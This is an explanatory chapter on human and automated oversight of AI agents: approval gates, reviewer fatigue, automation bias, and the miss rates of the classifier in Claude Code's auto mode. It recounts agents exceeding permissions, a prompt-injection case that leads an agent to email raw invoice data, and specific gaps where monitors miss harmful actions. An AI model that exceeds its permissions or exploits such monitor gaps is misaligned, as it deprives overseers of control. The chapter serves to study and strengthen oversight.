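The administrator may be asleep when the request arrives. The harness can keep waiting, or it can refuse or approve the call after a set time. Approving is the dangerous option, because the rule exists to have calls of this kind checked, and the administrator's silence is not evidence that this one is safe. If the harness wrongly refuses a call, the agent can propose it again in the morning, but a wrong approval may be impossible to undo.

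Using the earlier figures, if a deletion has a 1% chance of destroying \$1,000 of data, approving it by default costs \$10 on average. Refusing it and asking the 90% reviewer in the morning costs about \$3.60 plus the cost of the delay, so refusal is cheaper unless the delay costs more than about \$6.40. The harness rarely has good estimates of these numbers, which is another reason to refuse by default, since a person can correct a mistaken refusal.

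Waiting also leaves the folder alone, but it can stall the whole job. Joshi found that four of five harnesses wait indefinitely. Joshi recommends this when a person is present, because a refusal after a timeout is an answer the person never gave. If nobody is watching, as in a scheduled overnight run, Joshi recommends that the harness refuse at once and tell the model that nobody is there. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly denies calls that need approval in non-interactive runs, unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to refuse the action if the review times out or is unavailable.

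If the administrator stops the run while an approval request is pending, the harness should withdraw the request so that a later click on "allow" does nothing. It should also tell the model that nobody refused the request, or the model may treat the interruption as a decision about the folder.

If a job does harm when left unfinished, such as moving a database, the agent should ask for approval before the first step, so that the administrator can approve or refuse the whole move.

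### What a person can approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Approval gates appeared in 15 of the production systems but only 5 of the papers, while written policies appeared in 14 of the systems and 13 of the papers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found a similar contrast. Only 3 of the 21 proposed permission systems it reviewed relied on a person to decide during the run, while 4 of the 5 commercial agents it tested did so at least some of the time.

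The table gives examples of what gates ask people to approve, with products that Wang and colleagues name for each.

| What the person approves | Example for the storage agent | Products |
|---|---|---|
| A single call | Delete this folder | Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT Actions |
| A file change | Replace these four lines of the clean-up script | Claude Code, Devin |
| A wider permission | Write to the archive disk from now on | Gemini CLI, Codex |
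| A plan | Remove duplicates, then test data, and leave finance alone | Devin |

In products, most approval requests cover a single call, and these requests usually give the least information. Some show only the raw command, and others refer to "this action" with no context.

A file change is easier to judge because the harness can show the old and new lines side by side. The agent can also make the change in a working copy first and let the person inspect the result before it becomes final. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this post-execution review. It works for a script, but not for an email that has already been sent.

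A wider permission covers calls that nobody has seen yet. People often grant one by clicking "always allow" on a single request. The permission may then cover that exact command, every command that begins the same way, or everything the tool can do. It can be hard to narrow or revoke. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let users narrow an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke its access to a folder. They also saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking while the relevant permission was set to "Needs approval".

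Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and it happens early, when corrections are easy. But a plan omits details the agent hasn't worked out yet. In the September incident, a plan to clear and rebuild the test area would have looked sensible, because the agent's mistake was in how it handled the links. So a company that approves plans still needs separate approval for the most dangerous calls.

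### Why users reject more plans than single requests

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this to mean that people examine plans more closely, and suggests many users approve commands by reflex. That may well be true, though Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making automated review the default.

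Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. The only way to reject a plan in Claude Code's prompt is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change, so many of the rejections may be ordinary requests for changes. If users eventually accept every plan, a 39% rejection rate means about two rejections for every three accepted plans. Users have much less to improve in a request to run one routine command.

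Neither percentage measures how many harmful requests users catch. Out of 1,000 permission requests, users reject about 30. If 10 of the 1,000 are harmful, those 30 rejections could include all of them or none. The 3% figure is compatible with both careful review and severe approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Researchers can distinguish the two only by testing users with requests known to be harmful. The 39% figure does show that users are willing to send an agent back to try again.

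### A permitted step in a forbidden sequence

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the request shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling a company's supplier invoices. The user has told it to send the outside auditor only the totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection) that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to email the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

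The same thing can happen without an attacker. The storage agent might move the tax records into a folder called "duplicates" by mistake, and an hour later ask to delete the duplicates.

To make this history visible, Hossain and colleagues designed an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor outside the agent records each call and tracks where every file came from. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the new file inherits the recorded ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

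$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

This is deliberately cautious, because the raw rows stay in a file's ancestry even if the agent copied nothing from them. But a legitimate file of totals also comes from raw rows, so the monitor must consider how the agent produced the file as well as which inputs it used.

The ledger shows the user's original restriction, the exact pending call and a short statement of the combined effect, with links to the recorded events behind it. In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then has to judge whether sending it would break the restriction.

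Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, 6 of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions. The tasks had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
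| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers caught 45.0% of unsafe requests with the simplest interface and 75.8% with the ledger, while the false alarm rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, and it is uncertain whether volunteers catch more unsafe requests with the ledger. They approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended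 on links across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two interfaces.

Half the requests in the study were malicious, a much higher share than most reviewers would see. If reviewers blocked harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as in the study, then in the earlier example of 1,010 deletions, 10 of them harmful, switching from the short description to the ledger would stop about 3 more harmful deletions and block about 58 more harmless ones. Real reviewers might do worse. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

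The monitor can also work without a person, as a gate that blocks any call it classifies as forbidden or cannot fully trace. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small models. Each model went through 120 malicious and 120 benign runs with the gate off, and again with it on. Llama-3.1-8B carried out unauthorised actions in 52 malicious runs without the gate and 6 with it. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each model also completed four fewer benign runs with the gate on.

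These are large reductions, but the test compared the gate only with approving every call, so it does not show whether the gate is better than a human reviewer. The malicious runs also repeated only 24 attack templates. In a separate test of 120 forbidden calls, the monitor flagged 107. Without its record of earlier steps, the monitor detected only 16 of 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69.

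The gate also needs complete records. When some were missing, it blocked many calls because it couldn't trace them, so the agent completed only 76.7% of benign runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such calls to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them all.

### What approvals cost in time

Three hundred approvals take about 82 minutes with the short description, at the median of 16.3 seconds each, and 166 minutes with the ledger, at 33.2 seconds each. The true totals are probably higher, because a few long deliberations can raise the average above the median and because the reviewer loses time switching between requests and other work.

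The ledger can still save time if the harness requests approval less than half as often. Deciding on 147 requests with the ledger takes as long as deciding on 300 with the short description. A reduction of that size looks realistic for coding agents. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when commands could run without approval inside a sandbox, an isolated space on the machine. That would reduce 300 requests to 48, which would take about 27 minutes with the ledger.

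## What human reviewers notice and miss

To measure how often reviewers notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for an experiment it published in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

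The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, leaving 110 commands that neither blocked.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who approve without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the drop may be because they made up more of the testers who got that far. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

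The testers may have been careless because the code was not theirs and they had little reason to worry about damage to a test environment. Knowing they were being evaluated may instead have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It gave no false alarm rate for the testers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

A browser game suggests that people can usually recognise a destructive command if they are looking for one. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. But players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, while Anthropic's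 testers missed 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands they reviewed. The comparison is rough because the commands differed, but the players knew that their job was to find threats and they saw one every few seconds.

### Approval fatigue in everyday work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests in March 2026. By August, the rate was 97%. The rise may reflect approval fatigue, better agents or both.

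Many users turn off some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted with automatic approval on, which some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session.

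People who are careful with an agent's code may be less careful with its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This gap is serious because an agent can delete a file or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't keep them careful, though the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

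*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who review coding agents' pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) change over months. It covers 11,429 decisions by 400 reviewers, with each reviewer's decisions put in order and divided into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

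Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They had no direct measure of whether the code improved, but approvals rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents had simply improved, approvals should have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. Their other argument, that a reviewer with justified trust would still inspect the code as closely, is weak because it is sensible to spend less time checking a reliable source, and better code leaves less to comment on.

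A company may not notice this decline for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases where agents act faster than people can review their actions, and warns that it can begin well before any failure gets past reviewers.

### Vigilance and the expectation of danger

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published the founding experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events.

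In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test, in which participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one equal step each second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

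Mackworth's clock is a better model for watching an agent run than for approving its requests, because the pointer moves whether or not anyone is looking, while an approval gate waits for the reviewer. But later research found a second cause of missed signals that does apply to approvals. In many experiments, watchers could detect signals as well at the end as at the beginning, but had become less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were.

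Signal detection theory separates ability from willingness. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on $s$ for harmful ones. The reviewer blocks every request that seems more suspicious than a threshold $k$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, then

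$$\text{catch rate} = 1-\Phi(k-s), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(k).$$

A larger $s$ means a more able reviewer, and a larger $k$ a more reluctant one. With the chance of harm $q$, the loss $L$ and the benefit $B$ defined as before, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$k^* = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{(1-q)B}{qL}.$$

If half the requests are harmful, the best threshold for a reviewer with $s = 2$ who considers both kinds of mistake equally costly gives a catch rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. If 1% are harmful, the same reviewer should block almost nothing, and the catch rate falls to 10% even though the reviewer's ability hasn't changed. If 1% are harmful but a harmful deletion costs \$1,000 and a wrong refusal \$20, as in the earlier example, the best threshold gives a catch rate of 75%.

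Anthropic's testers may therefore have behaved fairly sensibly, given that they expected almost every request to be harmless and had nothing to lose. Users with real files at stake should set a lower threshold for rejecting a request. They might not, since they may go for months without seeing a harmful one and underestimate the damage it could do.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss more signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. Removing routine requests may therefore help reviewers notice dangerous ones, as well as saving them time.

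### Automation bias and the loss of situation awareness

An approval request, unlike a step of Mackworth's pointer, is a recommendation from a system that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such a system instead of checking other information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on some of the founding experiments on this bias, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

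In one experiment, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid.

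The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. The aid also raised their overall number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7. People can therefore show automation bias and still do better with automation than without it, although this count treats all mistakes as equally serious.

A reviewer overseeing the storage agent would make an omission error by overlooking the tax records in a list of duplicates because the agent had not flagged them. Approving the deletion of a folder visibly named "tax records" would be a commission error.

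Reviewers also need situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and why it matters. In the experiment that began research on its loss, an expert system handled a navigation task and then failed. Operators who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An administrator who returns from lunch to an approval request has not had that time to prepare.

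Bainbridge's main argument is that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must also take over when something goes wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people learn to diagnose faults only through practice and feedback. The central irony is that the better the automation works, the less practice operators get for handling its failures, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

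Another irony is that a company may install a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. The paper supports these points mainly with reasoning and examples from industry, so it doesn't show how quickly an administrator who has stopped sorting files would forget which folders matter.

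### Confidence in checking finished work

Reviewers can be wrong even when they have time to study what an agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

In the initial study, participants ran the agent themselves and could correct it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a youth ticket price it couldn't find. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

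The researchers then tested three ways to summarise a completed task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between summaries, so the type of summary may not explain the whole difference. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

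For the final study, the researchers built an interface organized around the requirements and assumptions, with each one linked to the evidence for it. New participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s |
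| Mean confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. The detailed results imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted more of the correct answers, two of which they had rejected with the original interface. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new interface.

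With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The rise in confidence is still plausible, because the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met, even when the agent's own record was mistaken.

### When more questions let more harm through

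The fall in the testers' catch rate during a session raises the possibility that asking a reviewer about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan's simulation, which appeared earlier as a reason to count attention among the costs of a question, represents the reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ requests as

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. If it sends too few, dangerous actions run without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive.

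Suppose the reviewer is past capacity but still above the floor of 20%. An extra question about an action with probability $q$ of being dangerous prevents $q\,r(\ell)$ dangerous actions on average. But it also lowers reliability by 0.02 for each later review. If $D$ of the later requests are dangerous, the extra question lets through about $0.02D$ more of them, so it does more harm than good when

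$$0.02D > q\,r(\ell).$$

If a reviewer is 80% reliable and has 10 dangerous requests still to come, asking them about an action is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous.

Turan found that, for a reviewer with a capacity of 50 requests, the best policy sent 72% of actions for review and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action for review let through 39% of them. This is only a simulation, and the finding that asking the reviewer too often can be harmful follows from the decline in reviewer reliability that Turan assumed.

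The result also depends on how well the guard chooses which actions to skip. If the guard skipped actions at random, sending more to the reviewer would always catch more dangerous ones on average, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of them. Turan's set of actions is also unusual, since 83 of the 125 need approval or should never run. In ordinary work $D$ would be much smaller, so each question would harm later reviews less.

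Anthropic's experiment provides a rough check on the shape of the curve. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and loses up to 80 percentage points, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and lost about 12 points. Asking fewer questions of reviewers like Anthropic's testers would avoid some fatigue but would not make them reliable.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Turan's model covers fatigue within one stream of requests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage can last much longer, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Oversight requires attention, situation awareness and knowledge of the work. People who delegate the work to agents get less practice at it, and people who spend their days approving routine actions get used to deciding quickly. They become less able to judge the next action and have more reason to rely on the agent's account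 of it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also affect the agents. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals such as user approval. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries, which would further weaken review. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence for lost skill is mostly indirect. It includes self-reports from developers and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

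One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This difference explains why the task is harder, but not why people could never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues respond better to the objection that clearer explanations will solve the problem, accepting that explanations can help but warning that they can also increase misplaced trust. That warning is consistent with the rise in confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed.

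Others argue that oversight will matter less as agents become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that no agent will be perfect, and that user approval is a poor guide to whether an agent deserves less supervision. Still, a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If an agent proposes a tenth as many harmful actions and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 75% to 10%, 64% fewer harmful actions get through. The company would be safer overall, but it would depend much more on the agent.

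Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies, and older experiments give some indication of which are likely to work. One remedy is deliberate friction, such as making reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Skitka tested milder versions in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and telling students that they must verify the instructions had no significant effect. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

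Bainbridge similarly points out that operators who are made to keep a log, an old method of forcing them to pay attention, can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An extra confirmation box probably has the same weakness. Having reviewers write down their decision first requires more thought, so Skitka's results don't rule it out. However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on automation.

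Breaks have better support, at least for monitoring. In Mackworth's test, a 30-minute break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers but did not test whether this helps. Anthropic's results suggest a limit to what breaks or rotation could achieve. If all the testers had performed as they did early in a session, their catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

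Rotation also has a drawback, because each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. Having two people review together avoids that problem, but Skitka found that pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skill by letting them control the process by hand for a short period each shift or practice on a simulator. An administrator could similarly sort a few folders without the agent each week. This should help them judge deletions that require knowledge of the company's files, but neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues measured its effect on approvals. It is unlikely to help much with inattention. Anthropic's testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, so many of the testers presumably knew enough to refuse.

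Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planting the errors in separate practice sessions would avoid this loss of trust. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals became rare.

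A company could still plant requests in live work to measure the catch rate, but it would need more than a handful. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50%, a test with 20 planted requests will usually give a result between about 28% and 72%, and a test with 100 will usually give one between about 40% and 60%. The harness must also prevent planted commands from running, whatever the reviewer clicks.

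## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for individual and Team plans, and in October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

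### One command from start to finish

Suppose the administrator tells the storage agent to "clear out the old test data", and the agent proposes a shell command that would delete a folder called test-2023 on a shared drive, outside the agent's project folder.

The harness first applies the usual deny, ask and allow rules, but auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command. A Python script can do almost anything, so such a rule would let the riskiest commands run without review.

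If no rule settles the matter, the harness checks whether the action only reads files or edits them inside the project folder. Most such actions run without review. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect project edits through version control, and that reviewing each one would slow routine coding. Deleting test-2023 doesn't qualify, so the harness sends it to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the filter allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same material again and reasons before it answers. Only this second stage can block the command.

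The slower check must determine whether the administrator's request covers the test-2023 folder. By default, the classifier should block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. A user can lift this block, but Anthropic says the user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. The administrator's request, "Clear out the old test data," doesn't name the folder, so the classifier should probably block the deletion. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the harness refuses the command.

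### The reviewer's evidence

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's messages or the results of tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate scan checks the results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

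Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. The classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions when the input included the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't always determine what a command will affect. In a clean-up like the one in September, the delete command might name only the test area, while the listing that could reveal the links inside it is a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see. Anthropic has since filled one gap of this kind. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work in a code repository, the harness checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the classifier.

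### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together. It measured them on 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by its employees' agents and on two sets of harmful actions. One set was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the other was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

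| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harness blocks an action only if both stages object. If $c_1$ and $f_1$ are the filter's catch rate and false alarm rate, and $c_2$ and $f_2$ are the shares of its justified and mistaken objections that the slower check upholds, then

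$$\text{catch rate} = c_1c_2, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = f_1f_2.$$

Anthropic's figures imply that the slower check upholds about 89% of the filter's justified objections ($c_2 \approx 0.89$) and about 5% of its mistaken ones ($f_2 \approx 0.05$). But it can't catch anything the filter has allowed, so adding it can only lower the catch rate.

Suppose 10 harmful actions are mixed in with the 10,000 harmless calls. The slower check prevents about 810 wrong blocks but lets through about one more harmful action. This is worthwhile if the harmful action costs less than about 780 wrong blocks, or about \$15,600 at the \$20 per wrong refusal assumed earlier. In auto mode, though, a wrong block often leads only to a retry. If each wrong block costs \$1, the limit falls to \$780.

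Wrong blocks also add up, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 calls with the fast filter alone, or about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents only nine missed actions out of 52. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

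### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

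Consent is harder to judge than danger because a command often shows what it will destroy, while the limits of the user's permission may be unstated. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 routine jobs, such as cleaning up old files, with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which are not sent to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

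Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 jobs with three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The automated reviewers approved 54% to 93% of forbidden actions. They blocked forbidden and permitted actions at such similar rates that the researchers found no significant evidence that the reviewers could distinguish between the two.

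However, the reviewers had little chance of catching the forbidden actions, because 132 of the 143 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer this. A cautious reviewer could still have blocked the deletion until the user said whose files to delete.

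Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
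| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Switching to a stronger model did not have the same effect. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers missed slightly more actions, and Claude Code's missed fewer only because the stronger model refused to carry out the slower check and the harness counted each refusal as a block. The reviewers were also inconsistent. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

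The experiment also suggests that withholding tool results is a mistake when requests state their limits. Knowing who owns a file, for example, helps a reviewer only if it also knows whose files are off limits. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with one common procedure. With the original requests, adding tool results didn't help, and the average miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated their limits, adding tool results cut the rate from 9% to 2%.

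Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 jobs with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action, and the share of jobs that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas an administrator may forget to mention something, such as the legal archive.

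### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, or at least the rule it applied, and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. The storage agent might move test-2023 to a recoverable bin or ask the administrator to confirm the folder by name. A false alarm therefore doesn't usually end the job.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval requests again. Approving the pending action turns auto mode back on. A limit is necessary because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts at the same goal are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance could be lower.

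During an unattended run, there may be no one to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Anthropic now says the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This saves a night's work when the classifier is wrong, but it also removes the stop in the case the limit was meant for, when an agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

### Harm in flagged sessions

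Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

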